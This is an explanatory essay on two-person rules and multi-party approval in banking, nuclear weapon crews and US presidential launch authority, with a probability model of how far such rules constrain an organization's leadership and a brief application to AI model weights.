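# Two-person rules: checks on individual insiders and checks on an organization's leadership

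## What a two-person rule does and whose conduct it checks

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before a specified act can happen. For example, a bank can fit its vault with a lock that needs both a key and a combination, then give the key to one clerk and the combination to another so that neither can reach the cash alone (BankersOnline, *Defining Internal Controls*, 2006). Banks apply such rules to cash and blank checks. Armed forces apply them to nuclear weapons (the two officers of a Minuteman missile crew each turn a key), and system administrators apply them to dangerous computer commands. Since 2023, some AI developers have applied them to model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model.

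Most of these rules target insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to the thing protected, such as a clerk who holds a key to a bank vault. Whether a rule requiring two clerks to open the vault also restrains the people who run the bank depends on who picked the clerks, who gives them orders and who can dismiss them. "Leadership" here means the people who have any of these powers over the approvers, or who can change the rule. For two vault clerks, that may be a branch manager rather than the chief executive.

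### Dual control, segregation of duties and multi-party approval

Dual control, the banking form of the two-person rule, requires two people to jointly open, release or approve something. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, also calls it "joint custody". Under the OCC's *Asset Management Operations and Controls*, at least two authorized people must handle client assets and carry out any transaction that moves them, so that nobody can transfer funds alone. The handbook also applies dual control to objects a thief could turn into money, such as unissued checks and check-signing machines.

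Susann Kunz, a bank consultant whose advice appears in BankersOnline's *ATM Vault Internal Controls*, recommends giving one employee the key to a cash machine and another the combination. Kunz opposes "dual presence", in which two employees merely go to the machine together. If one employee holds both the key and the combination, the other is only a witness, and the first can open the machine when the other is absent.

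Segregation of duties splits one transaction into steps done by different people, so that nobody can both commit and hide a fraud. In BankersOnline's example, one employee may enter debits to an account, and another, who may not make entries, reconciles it. The Association of Corporate Treasurers, a British professional body, describes a longer chain for a currency trade. A dealer in the front office agrees on the trade with a bank, a back-office manager approves the payment, and an administrator releases the payment to a bank account fixed in advance.

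People often confuse dual control with segregation of duties. Both defeat a thief who works alone, but at different points. Under dual control, the act cannot happen until both people have done their part. Under segregation of duties, an employee can complete a false entry alone, and the fraud fails later, when someone else compares the books. Dual control therefore suits irreversible acts, while segregation of duties suits routine transactions, where requiring two people for every entry would be too slow.

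A two-person rule is one form of multi-party approval, in which a set number of people from a larger group must approve an act, such as any two of five managers or any three of seven. The American rule on trust assets is an example. According to the OCC, the regulation (12 CFR 9.13) places those assets in the joint custody of at least two of the officers or employees designated by the bank's board of directors. A board may designate ten people, any two of whom are enough.

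### What the second person can do

A second person can catch an honest mistake. The Association of Corporate Treasurers considers this a benefit in its own right, because treasury work is so complex that someone will almost inevitably make a mistake, and finding it promptly makes it cheaper to fix. The second person must know the task well enough to recognize a mistake. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task.

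The OCC's *Internal Control* warns that even well-trained staff with the best intentions can become distracted, careless or confused. A partner can make this worse, because each may leave the checking to the other. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, discusses a model of such shirking by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which a lone guard at a nuclear site is 75% effective and every added guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the same figures applied to people checking for errors, one checker would miss 25% of them. Two checkers who worked independently would together miss about 6%, but if working together lowered each one's effectiveness to 60%, they would miss 16%. The second checker would still help, but less than if the two worked independently. Bunn points out that no public data show how strong the effect is, and that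 a small change in the assumptions gives a much milder result. Sagan also worried that a single fault, such as a traitor among the guards, could disable all of them at once, and that people might overcompensate, taking more risks because they trust the backup. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three concerns.

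The second person can also stop a lone wrongdoer, even without being suspicious or paying much attention. A clerk who has only the key and wants to steal would have to ask the clerk with the combination for help, and asking is dangerous. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists "dual authorization" for computer commands as a way to reduce the risk from insiders.

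An approver who has to refuse a superior faces a different problem. The superior may be breaking no visible rule, may have a plausible reason, and may control the approver's pay, next posting and employment. The approver needs some protection against the consequences of saying no, which a second lock or password doesn't provide. Accountants call this danger management override, and the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, warns that managers are in a unique position to commit fraud by overriding controls that otherwise appear to work.

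### A model of the employee and the leader

The figures in this model are invented, as an illustration of how the arithmetic runs. Suppose that each employee with access would abuse it with probability 1 in 1,000. If one employee can act alone, that is the risk. If the act takes two employees, and the willingness of one has no bearing on the willingness of the other, the probability that both would do it is

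1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

*Separation of Duties*, a Missouri Office of Administration guideline for state agencies, also assumes, without giving figures, that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than misconduct by one. Collusion means agreement between the people who were meant to check each other.

The protection depends heavily on the two clerks being independent, and clerks who share an office may also share a grievance. If a dishonest clerk could persuade the other one time in ten, the joint probability would be 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher than if the clerks were independent, but still ten times lower than with no rule. For this reason, NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, which gives a pair less time to become accomplices.

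Now put a leader in the employee's place. The leader wants to do something improper and needs one co-signer. There are 20 subordinates with the authority to sign, and each would comply with probability 0.1. The leader fails only if all 20 refuse, so the probability of success is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88.

If the rule had named one fixed person as co-signer, the figure would be 10%, because the leader could ask only that person. Both versions require the same number of signatures.

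| People who may co-sign | Leader succeeds if each complies with probability 0.1 | Leader succeeds if each complies with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Requiring more signatures gives limited protection if the leader can choose who signs. A leader who needs any two willing people out of the 20 still has about a 61% chance of finding them, compared with 1% if the rule names both people. Similar attitudes among the staff work against the leader. If all 20 would comply together or refuse together, the leader gains nothing by asking more people, and the probability falls back to 10%. Real workforces presumably lie somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

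A junior employee cannot search in the same way, because any colleague who refuses may report the request. Suppose, generously, that colleagues would agree to help the junior as readily as they obey the leader, one time in ten, and that half of those who refuse report the request. Each request then succeeds with probability 0.1, is reported with probability 0.45, and is otherwise refused without a report. The chance of finding an accomplice before somebody reports is at most 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%, however many colleagues there are. If only 1 in 1,000 would agree, which is more realistic, the chance is at most about 0.2%. The junior also cannot offer promotion or threaten dismissal, and usually does not choose who works the shift. A leader's request can pass for an ordinary instruction, and a subordinate who objects to it may find that complaints go to the leader.

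The power to dismiss approvers has the same effect as a large pool. If the rule names one fixed approver, who refuses, and the leader appoints a replacement, the leader gets two chances, with a combined 19% probability of approval. After nine replacements, the probability is 65%, the same as for a pool of ten. Dismissals are slower and more conspicuous than asking around the office, and the delay may be enough to prevent the action, but the rule itself doesn't stop the leader from replacing approvers until one agrees.

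### What the rule costs

Every two-person rule also delays some legitimate acts. If two people are each available 95% of the time and their absences are unrelated, both are available about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Requiring both people therefore reduces the share of legitimate acts that can go ahead at once from 95% to about 90%.

Waiting for a second person may be dangerous in an emergency. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. A two-person rule also requires more staff. Bunn observes that a small guard force may not have enough people to keep two on every critical task, and the OCC accepts that small institutions may have to borrow staff from other departments or rely on substitute controls.

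A larger pool of approvers nearly eliminates the delay. If any two of five people can approve, and each is available 95% of the time, at least two are available more than 99.99% of the time. But if each approver has a 10% chance of complying with a leader's improper request, the chance that the leader can find two who will comply is 8%, compared with 1% when the two approvers are fixed. The spare approvers who cover for an ill colleague also give the leader more people to ask after a refusal. An organization worried only about its clerks should readily choose the larger pool, but one worried about its leadership has to weigh the shorter delays against this added risk.

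### When a check can bind the leadership

A second signature can restrain a leader only if the leader cannot choose the approver, give them orders or dismiss them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) judge any supervisor's independence by who can fire that person and who pays their pension. They propose that AI laboratories have a supervisor with the power to halt certain acts, who does not report to the chief executive and whom the laboratory cannot dismiss. Their model for independence is NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software on which astronauts' lives depend.

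Banks have made their checks partly independent of the managers being checked. The Association of Corporate Treasurers prefers separate reporting lines for the people who make trades and the people who settle them, so that a dealing manager cannot instruct both. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* calls for an audit committee made up only of outside directors, who may hire the internal auditors, judge their work and set their pay. The auditors then depend on the board rather than the chief executive. However, the Federal Reserve warns that a board may be failing in its duties if management, a single director or a shareholder has excessive influence over it. Having the board designate vault custodians protects against a branch manager, but it too protects against a chief executive only to the extent that the board is independent.

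The leader must also be unable to change or bypass the rule. In computer systems, bypassing it often involves the administrator who assigns access. The OCC notes that such administrators can alter records as well as permissions, and calls for an independent review of everything they enter. A leader who can instruct the administrator could have a second account opened and supply both approvals. Emergency exceptions are another way around the rule. NIST provides for a recorded override of access controls when life or a critical mission is at stake. Each organization defines the conditions for the override and who may invoke it, so leaders who write that definition could let themselves avoid the second approval. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* similarly says that AI developers' information security should be robust against senior executives.

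Finally, the approver must see enough to judge the request, and see it in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues list information, authority, independence and time as what people need to control a technical system. Even an approver whom nobody can dismiss will sign improper requests along with proper ones if they see only a form with a reference number on it.

An approver may still comply when all these conditions are met. In the model, the conditions prevent the leader from searching for a willing approver, but there is still a 10% chance that the one fixed approver complies. Protection from dismissal should lower that chance, by an amount that depends on the person and the institution. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern about the bank for years. It never used its strongest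 powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

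## Nuclear weapon crews under the two-person rule, from the 1950s

In the early years of the nuclear arsenal, a single American serviceman with access to a weapon might have been able to set it off. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then a research institute working for the Air Force, recalled in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) that US nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. Iklé's study called for a second person at every critical control at all times and for coded locks on weapons and missiles. He recalled that General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, date the memorandum to October 1958 and call it a key document in the history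 of nuclear safety.

Iklé was describing his own influence, and there is less written evidence than his story suggests. In *Two-Person Control*, a history prepared for the weapons laboratory Sandia, Pedersen (2017) could not trace the nuclear rule to a specific founding procedure. The earliest evidence Pedersen found was a memorandum from President Kennedy in June 1962. Custodians of money and valuables had already used the practice in the nineteenth century.

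The U.S. Air Force calls its version the two-person concept. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) says the purpose is to “minimize and detect opportunities” for one person, acting alone, to mishandle or tamper with a nuclear weapon, the system that carries it or a critical component. In 2013, the Air Force stated a stronger aim, which was to make sure that a lone individual “cannot” do this. The newer wording is more realistic because two people can be distracted at the same moment. Both versions cover mistakes as well as sabotage, but only by one person, so a commander who orders two people to do something improper together falls outside the stated purpose.

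### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The Minuteman III is the United States' land-based intercontinental missile. Its launch officers work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, in control centers 60 feet underground (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Five of these centers serve a squadron of 50 missiles.

The launch sequence begins with an order from the president, who needs no one else's approval. The crew hears the order as a coded message over a speaker. The message contains information the crew does not already have, because under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a missile crew needs a launch code from outside before it can dispatch a missile. U.S. Air Force safety rules also forbid any individual, courier team or installation team from holding, at the same time, codes and decoding devices that together would reveal what a launch requires.

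The crew then enables the missile with a code. In an interview for the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Major Christopher Picinni, a senior code controller, compared this step to cocking a pistol.

A small red steel safe above the deputy commander's panel has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The safe holds two launch keys and two sealed authenticators, which crews call “cookies”. Each officer cracks open one cookie and compares the values inside with those in the message. According to an unsigned account, *How to launch nuclear missile* (2014), a crew that finds a mismatch must ask its wing command post to rebroadcast the message, and may not turn the keys until it has resolved the mismatch. In the National Park Service's account, the officers verify the message before opening the safe, so the order of the steps may have changed over the decades.

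The comparison protects against a forged or garbled order, but the officers cannot use it to judge whether the president has a good reason for a genuine order.

The commander next reads out the codes, the deputy repeats them, and the two turn their keys together. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the key switches in the older control rooms were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the Titan II missile relied on the same separation. Wiese describes a later arrangement in which the crew must turn a key and three other launch switches at the same time, which would occupy all four hands.

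This separation matters because the partners do not always watch each other. In the mid-1970s, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, shortened the shift from 36 to 24 hours and cut the number of crew members by a third. One officer could now sleep inside the center while the other kept watch, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. An officer whose partner was asleep still could not open both locks or turn both keys.

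A successful key turn sends only one "launch vote" to the missile, and a launch takes votes from two separate crews. A center can also try to inhibit a launch, which gives crews a way to resist a rogue crew. But Picinni told Wiese that several centers together can override a center that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. An airborne command post can also launch the missiles if the ground crews are dead or compromised.

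The rule therefore lets either officer block the crew's vote, but no single crew can block the launch. If, to use an invented figure, each officer independently had a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order, a crew would fail to vote 19% of the time. At least four of a squadron's five crews would have to fail to stop its launch, and the chance of that is only about 0.6%, even before counting the airborne command post. The designers wanted spare crews in case an enemy destroyed some of the centers, but the spares also keep one officer's refusal from stopping the launch.

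A launch from a ballistic missile submarine involves many more people. Pedersen, drawing on a 1987 Brookings Institution study, describes a procedure in which the entire crew hears that a launch order has arrived. Two teams of officers, which exclude the captain, the navigator and the weapons officers, then verify the order. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence hold the keys and hand them over only after verification. A captain who invented an order would have to deceive or recruit much of the crew.

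### No-lone zones, personnel screening and coded locks

Most work under the two-person rule is maintenance, storage and transport. The Air Force sets up "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components, and nobody may be alone in these zones with an opportunity to tamper. Having that opportunity is a violation even if the person touches nothing, and anyone who detects a violation must report it. A worker may go alone into a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. An unqualified visitor needs two qualified escorts, and the guard at the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside.

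Each member of a two-person team must recognize an incorrect act and take immediate steps to stop it. This duty gives a junior member written grounds for stopping a senior partner. However, the unit's commander authorizes both members. Training and screening requirements limit whom the commander can choose, but the second person remains under the commander's authority.

The Air Force permits deviations from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as such an emergency. Because a single-seat aircraft cannot carry a second person, the Air Force also has rules about who may fly one loaded with nuclear weapons.

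The armed forces screen the people who fill these posts through the Personnel Reliability Program, now called the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. The Department of Defense says the screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files, a check of professional qualifications and an interview, followed by periodic reassessment. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The Air Force also bars people from teams that could give them access to a weapon if they have “Sigma 14” access, which covers information on how someone might defeat a weapon's protections.

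Screening makes the rule a stronger check on unstable or disloyal insiders, but it may make it a weaker check on leaders. According to Wiese, the program removes people who might launch without a presidential order and also people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Strategic deterrence depends on removing both groups, because an enemy has to believe that crews would carry out a retaliatory order. Because the Air Force has selected crew members partly for their willingness to launch, their agreement is very weak evidence that an order is justified, though it is good evidence that the order is authentic.

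Screening also cannot protect a reliable person from coercion. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) gives the example of the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. In 2004, robbers took the families of two bank officials hostage to force the officials to cooperate, and stole about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the two officials as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. Coded locks on nuclear weapons address the danger that both members of a pair are coerced or collude.

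A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until somebody enters the correct code. The people guarding the weapon do not normally have the code, so two of them could agree to misuse it and still fail. Some early versions had a five-digit combination split between the two people who set the lock. Pedersen explains that one knew the first two digits, the other knew the last two, and both knew the middle digit.

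Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out four aims for these locks in 1962. They were to stop "an individual psychotic", satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. The two-person rule was a reasonable way to meet only the first aim, and the other three required a lock whose code was kept elsewhere.

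A code held elsewhere can also restrain a senior commander. General Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, later recalled worrying that Power could launch the force under certain conditions. If the president or the Joint Chiefs of Staff hold the code, such a commander must get it from them, provided he cannot change the lock.

*How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, as claiming that Strategic Air Command quietly set the Minuteman locks to all zeros, a combination that everyone knew. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had insisted on the locks in the 1960s, was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" to learn of it decades later. The Air Force has denied that it ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair is right, launching still required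 two people to turn the keys, but the locks meant to restrain the command as a whole gave no protection.

### The British and American keys to the Thor missiles

The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1958 required keys from officers of two countries. The Royal Air Force operated the 60 missiles, while American personnel kept custody of the nuclear warheads. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed to make any launch decision jointly.

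Both keyholders on a Minuteman crew serve in the same air force under the same president. On a Thor site, one officer was British and the other American, and neither the British prime minister nor the US president could instruct, promote or dismiss the other country's officer. Either government could therefore prevent a launch without any officer having to disobey orders. If London ordered a launch and Washington refused, the warhead would remain unarmed even if every British officer from the base to the chief of staff obeyed. London could likewise keep the missile on the ground if Washington wanted to fire.

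The veto depended on each side keeping physical control of its own key. The American officers worked on British bases among British forces, who could in principle have overpowered them. Wiesner's concern about allied misuse and forcible seizure explains why the United States wanted coded locks on weapons abroad in addition to its own custodians. The veto covered only the Thors. Both countries also had bombers with their own nuclear weapons, which each could use without the other's key.

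The Thors left service in 1963, but allied personnel are still involved with American weapons in Europe. The Air Force lets foreign nationals join a two-person team at some allied bases if their government applies equivalent screening. An American custodian must remain in the areas that contain the weapons until an authorized release. This protects American control over the weapons, although the host country can refuse to let its pilots fly them.

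### The failures at Minot and Malmstrom

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for transfer to another base. They believed the missiles carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear warheads. The airmen who took the missiles out of storage should have checked each one but did not. The crews who moved and loaded the missiles also missed the mistake. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the six with dummies.

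The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it sat for hours before ground staff noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the warheads had left storage. They were not armed, and none detonated.

Several teams missed the Minot error, and each seems to have relied on the one before it. Having two people present would have helped only if at least one had looked at the warheads. Because everyone thought the missiles were harmless, nobody applied the other safeguards for nuclear weapons either. Defense Secretary Robert Gates later appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. In its *Phase I Report* (2008), the task force blamed a serious decline in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission, a problem that began well above the loading crews.

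In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. It first said that 34 officers had cheated or known of the cheating. By the end of the month, it had suspended 92 of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base. Investigators had found the messages while looking into a separate drug case.

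The officers did not misuse any weapon, and Air Force leaders said that the missiles had remained safe. But the two-person rule depends on partners who can spot an error and are willing to report each other. The cheating meant that test results were not reliable evidence of competence, and dozens of officers had evidently chosen not to report colleagues. If the base had paired its officers at random, both members of about 23% of crews would have been among the 92 suspended. Such crews fall far short of the independence that makes two people much safer than one.

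Commanders had contributed to the problem by using perfect scores to decide who deserved promotion, even though the pass mark was 90%. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James concluded that this had created undue stress and fear. The checks between crew members had not revealed any of this. In March 2014, the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

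### Sagan's argument against adding guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that more security staff could make nuclear sites less secure. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, officials rushed to add guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan objected that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect one another's behavior. Extra guards can share a fault, leave the work to one another, or make everybody overconfident.

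Both people in a pair may be disloyal. Bunn and Sagan describe how Indian officials increased the security around Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, after threats over the army's assault on the Sikh Golden Temple, but concentrated on attackers from outside. Two of Gandhi's Sikh guards, a long-serving favorite and a newcomer, then conspired to kill her, so adding a guard had supplied an accomplice. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

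The harm from shirking depends on the assumptions. Sagan's model subtracts a fixed amount from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn replied that it would be more plausible to multiply each guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each addition. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
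|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under all three assumptions, two guards are better than one. In Sagan's figures, adding guards does harm only from the third guard on, and the fall to zero at six is hard to reconcile with the many sites that employ far larger forces. Bunn also argues that a larger force can be more effective, because guards who expect to lose may run away, while those who think they can win are more likely to fight. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 would matter much less. Russia's nuclear guard forces require three people for critical tasks, rather than two.

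Sagan's argument is strongest for inspection work. An inspector at Minot could skip an inspection, assuming others would do it, and the missiles still moved. A Minuteman officer cannot rely on a colleague in the same way, because the crew's launch vote is not sent until both officers have turned their keys. Physical locks therefore prevent much of the shirking, but they do not protect against two officers who share a loyalty or make the same mistake.

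Overconfidence affects both kinds of work. Sagan credits the American reliability programs with keeping serious insider cases rare, but warns in CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* that relative success can lead to complacency. Bunn proposes measuring such effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, where guards and pretend terrorists fight with harmless weapons. This is difficult because the guards know when a test is under way, and they are least likely to shirk when they know someone is watching.

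## The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, from 1973

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He had served with the Air Rescue Service in Vietnam and held the Distinguished Flying Cross. In training, he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

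The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he got no answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It argued before a board of inquiry that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975. General Russell Dougherty claimed that Hering had set his own conditions for turning the key. Hering denied this and said he had always been willing to obey. He had assumed there were checks on the president and wanted to know what they were.

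His question showed that the crew rule does not guard against an unfit president. Launch officers compare codes to find out whether an order is genuine, and a drunk or deranged president can still send a genuine order. Both officers would be following procedure if they launched, and adding a third officer to compare the same codes would make no difference. The president can legally give the order without anyone's consent, a power known as sole authority.

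### How one person came to hold the authority

The president's sole authority began as a check on the armed forces. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a history and analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote on a memorandum about a third bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan without President Truman's express authority. Until then, Truman had mostly let the military carry out its plans. In 1948, he refused to hand custody of the bombs to the armed forces because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The National Security Council made the president's control over the use of the bombs formal policy that September.

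For a few years, Britain held a veto over American use of atomic weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use them against a third party without the other's consent. A US president cannot appoint or dismiss a British prime minister, so the agreement constrained the president in a way that no adviser could. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 voided it. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked in 1950 for a written promise of consultation, Truman offered only a "desire" to keep him informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO promised consultation as circumstances or time allowed. The British key to the Thor missiles was a firmer check than any of these promises, because the missiles physically could not be launched without it.

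Presidents also delegated some of their authority to commanders in advance, a practice called pre-delegation. In 1956, Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959, he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders in force until 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson revised them after all the advisers at an October 1968 meeting recommended doing so. The last formal delegation that Knight-Boyle identifies, to the head of North American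 air defense, ended in 1992.

Pre-delegation gave commanders the legal authority to launch, which is different from the physical ability. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders kept some technical ability to fire their missiles until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting the missiles with a coded control device. The president has the authority to order a launch but cannot carry it out alone. He needs other people to authenticate the order, encode it, transmit it and turn the keys. Any check on a launch order therefore depends on what those people are allowed to do and what they know when they must act.

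### From the president to the crews

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the first, satellites detect missiles in flight, and officers bring senior officials and then the president into an emergency conference. In the second, the president contacts a command center unprompted, and the order then passes through the same people.

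The president can first consult advisers, including the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. But the president does not have to consult them and can proceed even if they all object. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strike options, which a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. Military lawyers review these options in advance, so an officer who is ordered to carry one out may find it harder to call the order unlawful, even though its legality also depends on the circumstances.

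Next, the president must prove his identity to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, using a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* adds that the defense secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president. That official does not have to consent to the order. The code also gives no evidence of the president's state of mind, so this step does not answer Hering's question.

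The senior officer at the command center and the head of Strategic Command can do more than authenticate, because they would see the warning data and have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If they were not, an officer's job would be to ask the president for more information before going further. No president has tested whether officers would refuse an illegal launch order. Kehler called it "implausible" that they would simply carry one out, but conceded that it was theoretically possible.

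If the officers are satisfied, the command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can transmit it within a minute. Missile and submarine crews authenticate the message. They too have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but the message contains only targeting and unlocking instructions, so they can't tell from it why the president wants a strike or whether an attack is under way. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, submarine missiles can be ready in about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall either kind after launch.

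### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Senior officials are said to have tried twice to insert themselves into this chain. In 1974, during Nixon's last months in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a nuclear order. Knight-Boyle's source is Schlesinger's obituary in *The New York Times*, published 40 years later, rather than a written instruction from the time. The story is evidence that Schlesinger was worried, but it leaves unclear exactly what he ordered and whether the officers would have complied.

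There is better evidence about General Mark Milley, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came from the president. He had also assured his Chinese counterpart in phone calls that the United States was not planning an attack. That September, he publicly defended the calls and his review of the launch procedures before a House committee.

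Neither man could veto an order. The default chain of command in federal law runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commands, so it did not include Milley. According to Brookings, the law also lets the president set up a different chain, which could leave out the defense secretary. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow either man's instruction over the president's. Telephoning Milley would have alerted a senior person and perhaps gained some time, but an officer who refused to act until Milley agreed might have been disobeying a lawful order.

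### Minutes to decide, and the officers who might refuse

Supporters of sole authority argue that a president facing an attack may not have time to get a second person's approval. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a Russian intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the continental United States, and ground radars can detect it roughly 10 minutes after launch. If the president waits for the radars, and the order then takes a minute to send and two to carry out, at most 17 minutes remain to reach the president, brief him and make the decision. Experts estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Trying to reach a second approver who was asleep, cut off or dead could use up all of that time.

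The speed is meant to deter an attack. An enemy who believed that the United States would hesitate might hope to destroy its missiles in their silos, and if two leaders had to agree, the enemy could block a launch by killing or isolating either one. Supporters also value civilian control, and a veto would let an unelected general or cabinet member overrule an elected president.

The argument from speed is much weaker for a first strike, since no missiles are on their way. The argument is also incomplete for retaliation. Dumbacher notes that US forces can absorb an initial attack and still strike back, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while under attack. A president who waits might lose the land-based missiles. Supporters of sole authority for first strikes need a different argument. One example is that allies without nuclear weapons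 want the United States to be willing to use its own against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage by non-nuclear means.

A president with so little time could also make a mistake. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he wondered how anyone could apply reason with six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". In 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming missile. The worker's agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting it, longer than a Russian missile would take to arrive. The armed forces were not misled because they had detected no missile, but a similar mistake in the middle of a crisis might be harder to dismiss. A second approver who saw the same false warning would be under the same pressure and could easily make the same mistake.

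Supporters reply that the officers would stop an unlawful order. Officers do have a duty to do so, but it is narrow. Brookings cites the military's manual for courts-martial, under which an officer may infer that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". Disobeying a lawful command in wartime can carry the death penalty, so an officer who refuses an order risks severe punishment if he is wrong about the law. An officer who obeys is protected unless he knew, or any person of ordinary sense would have known, that the order was unlawful.

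War makes a patently illegal order harder to recognize. The law of armed conflict requires an attack to be necessary, to distinguish military targets from civilians and to keep harm in proportion to its military advantage. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. He considered it proportionate if planners could show it would have that effect. A court could rule on such a claim only afterward. Weaver was not very worried that a president would launch out of the blue, but he saw little protection against one who was "erratic in a war".

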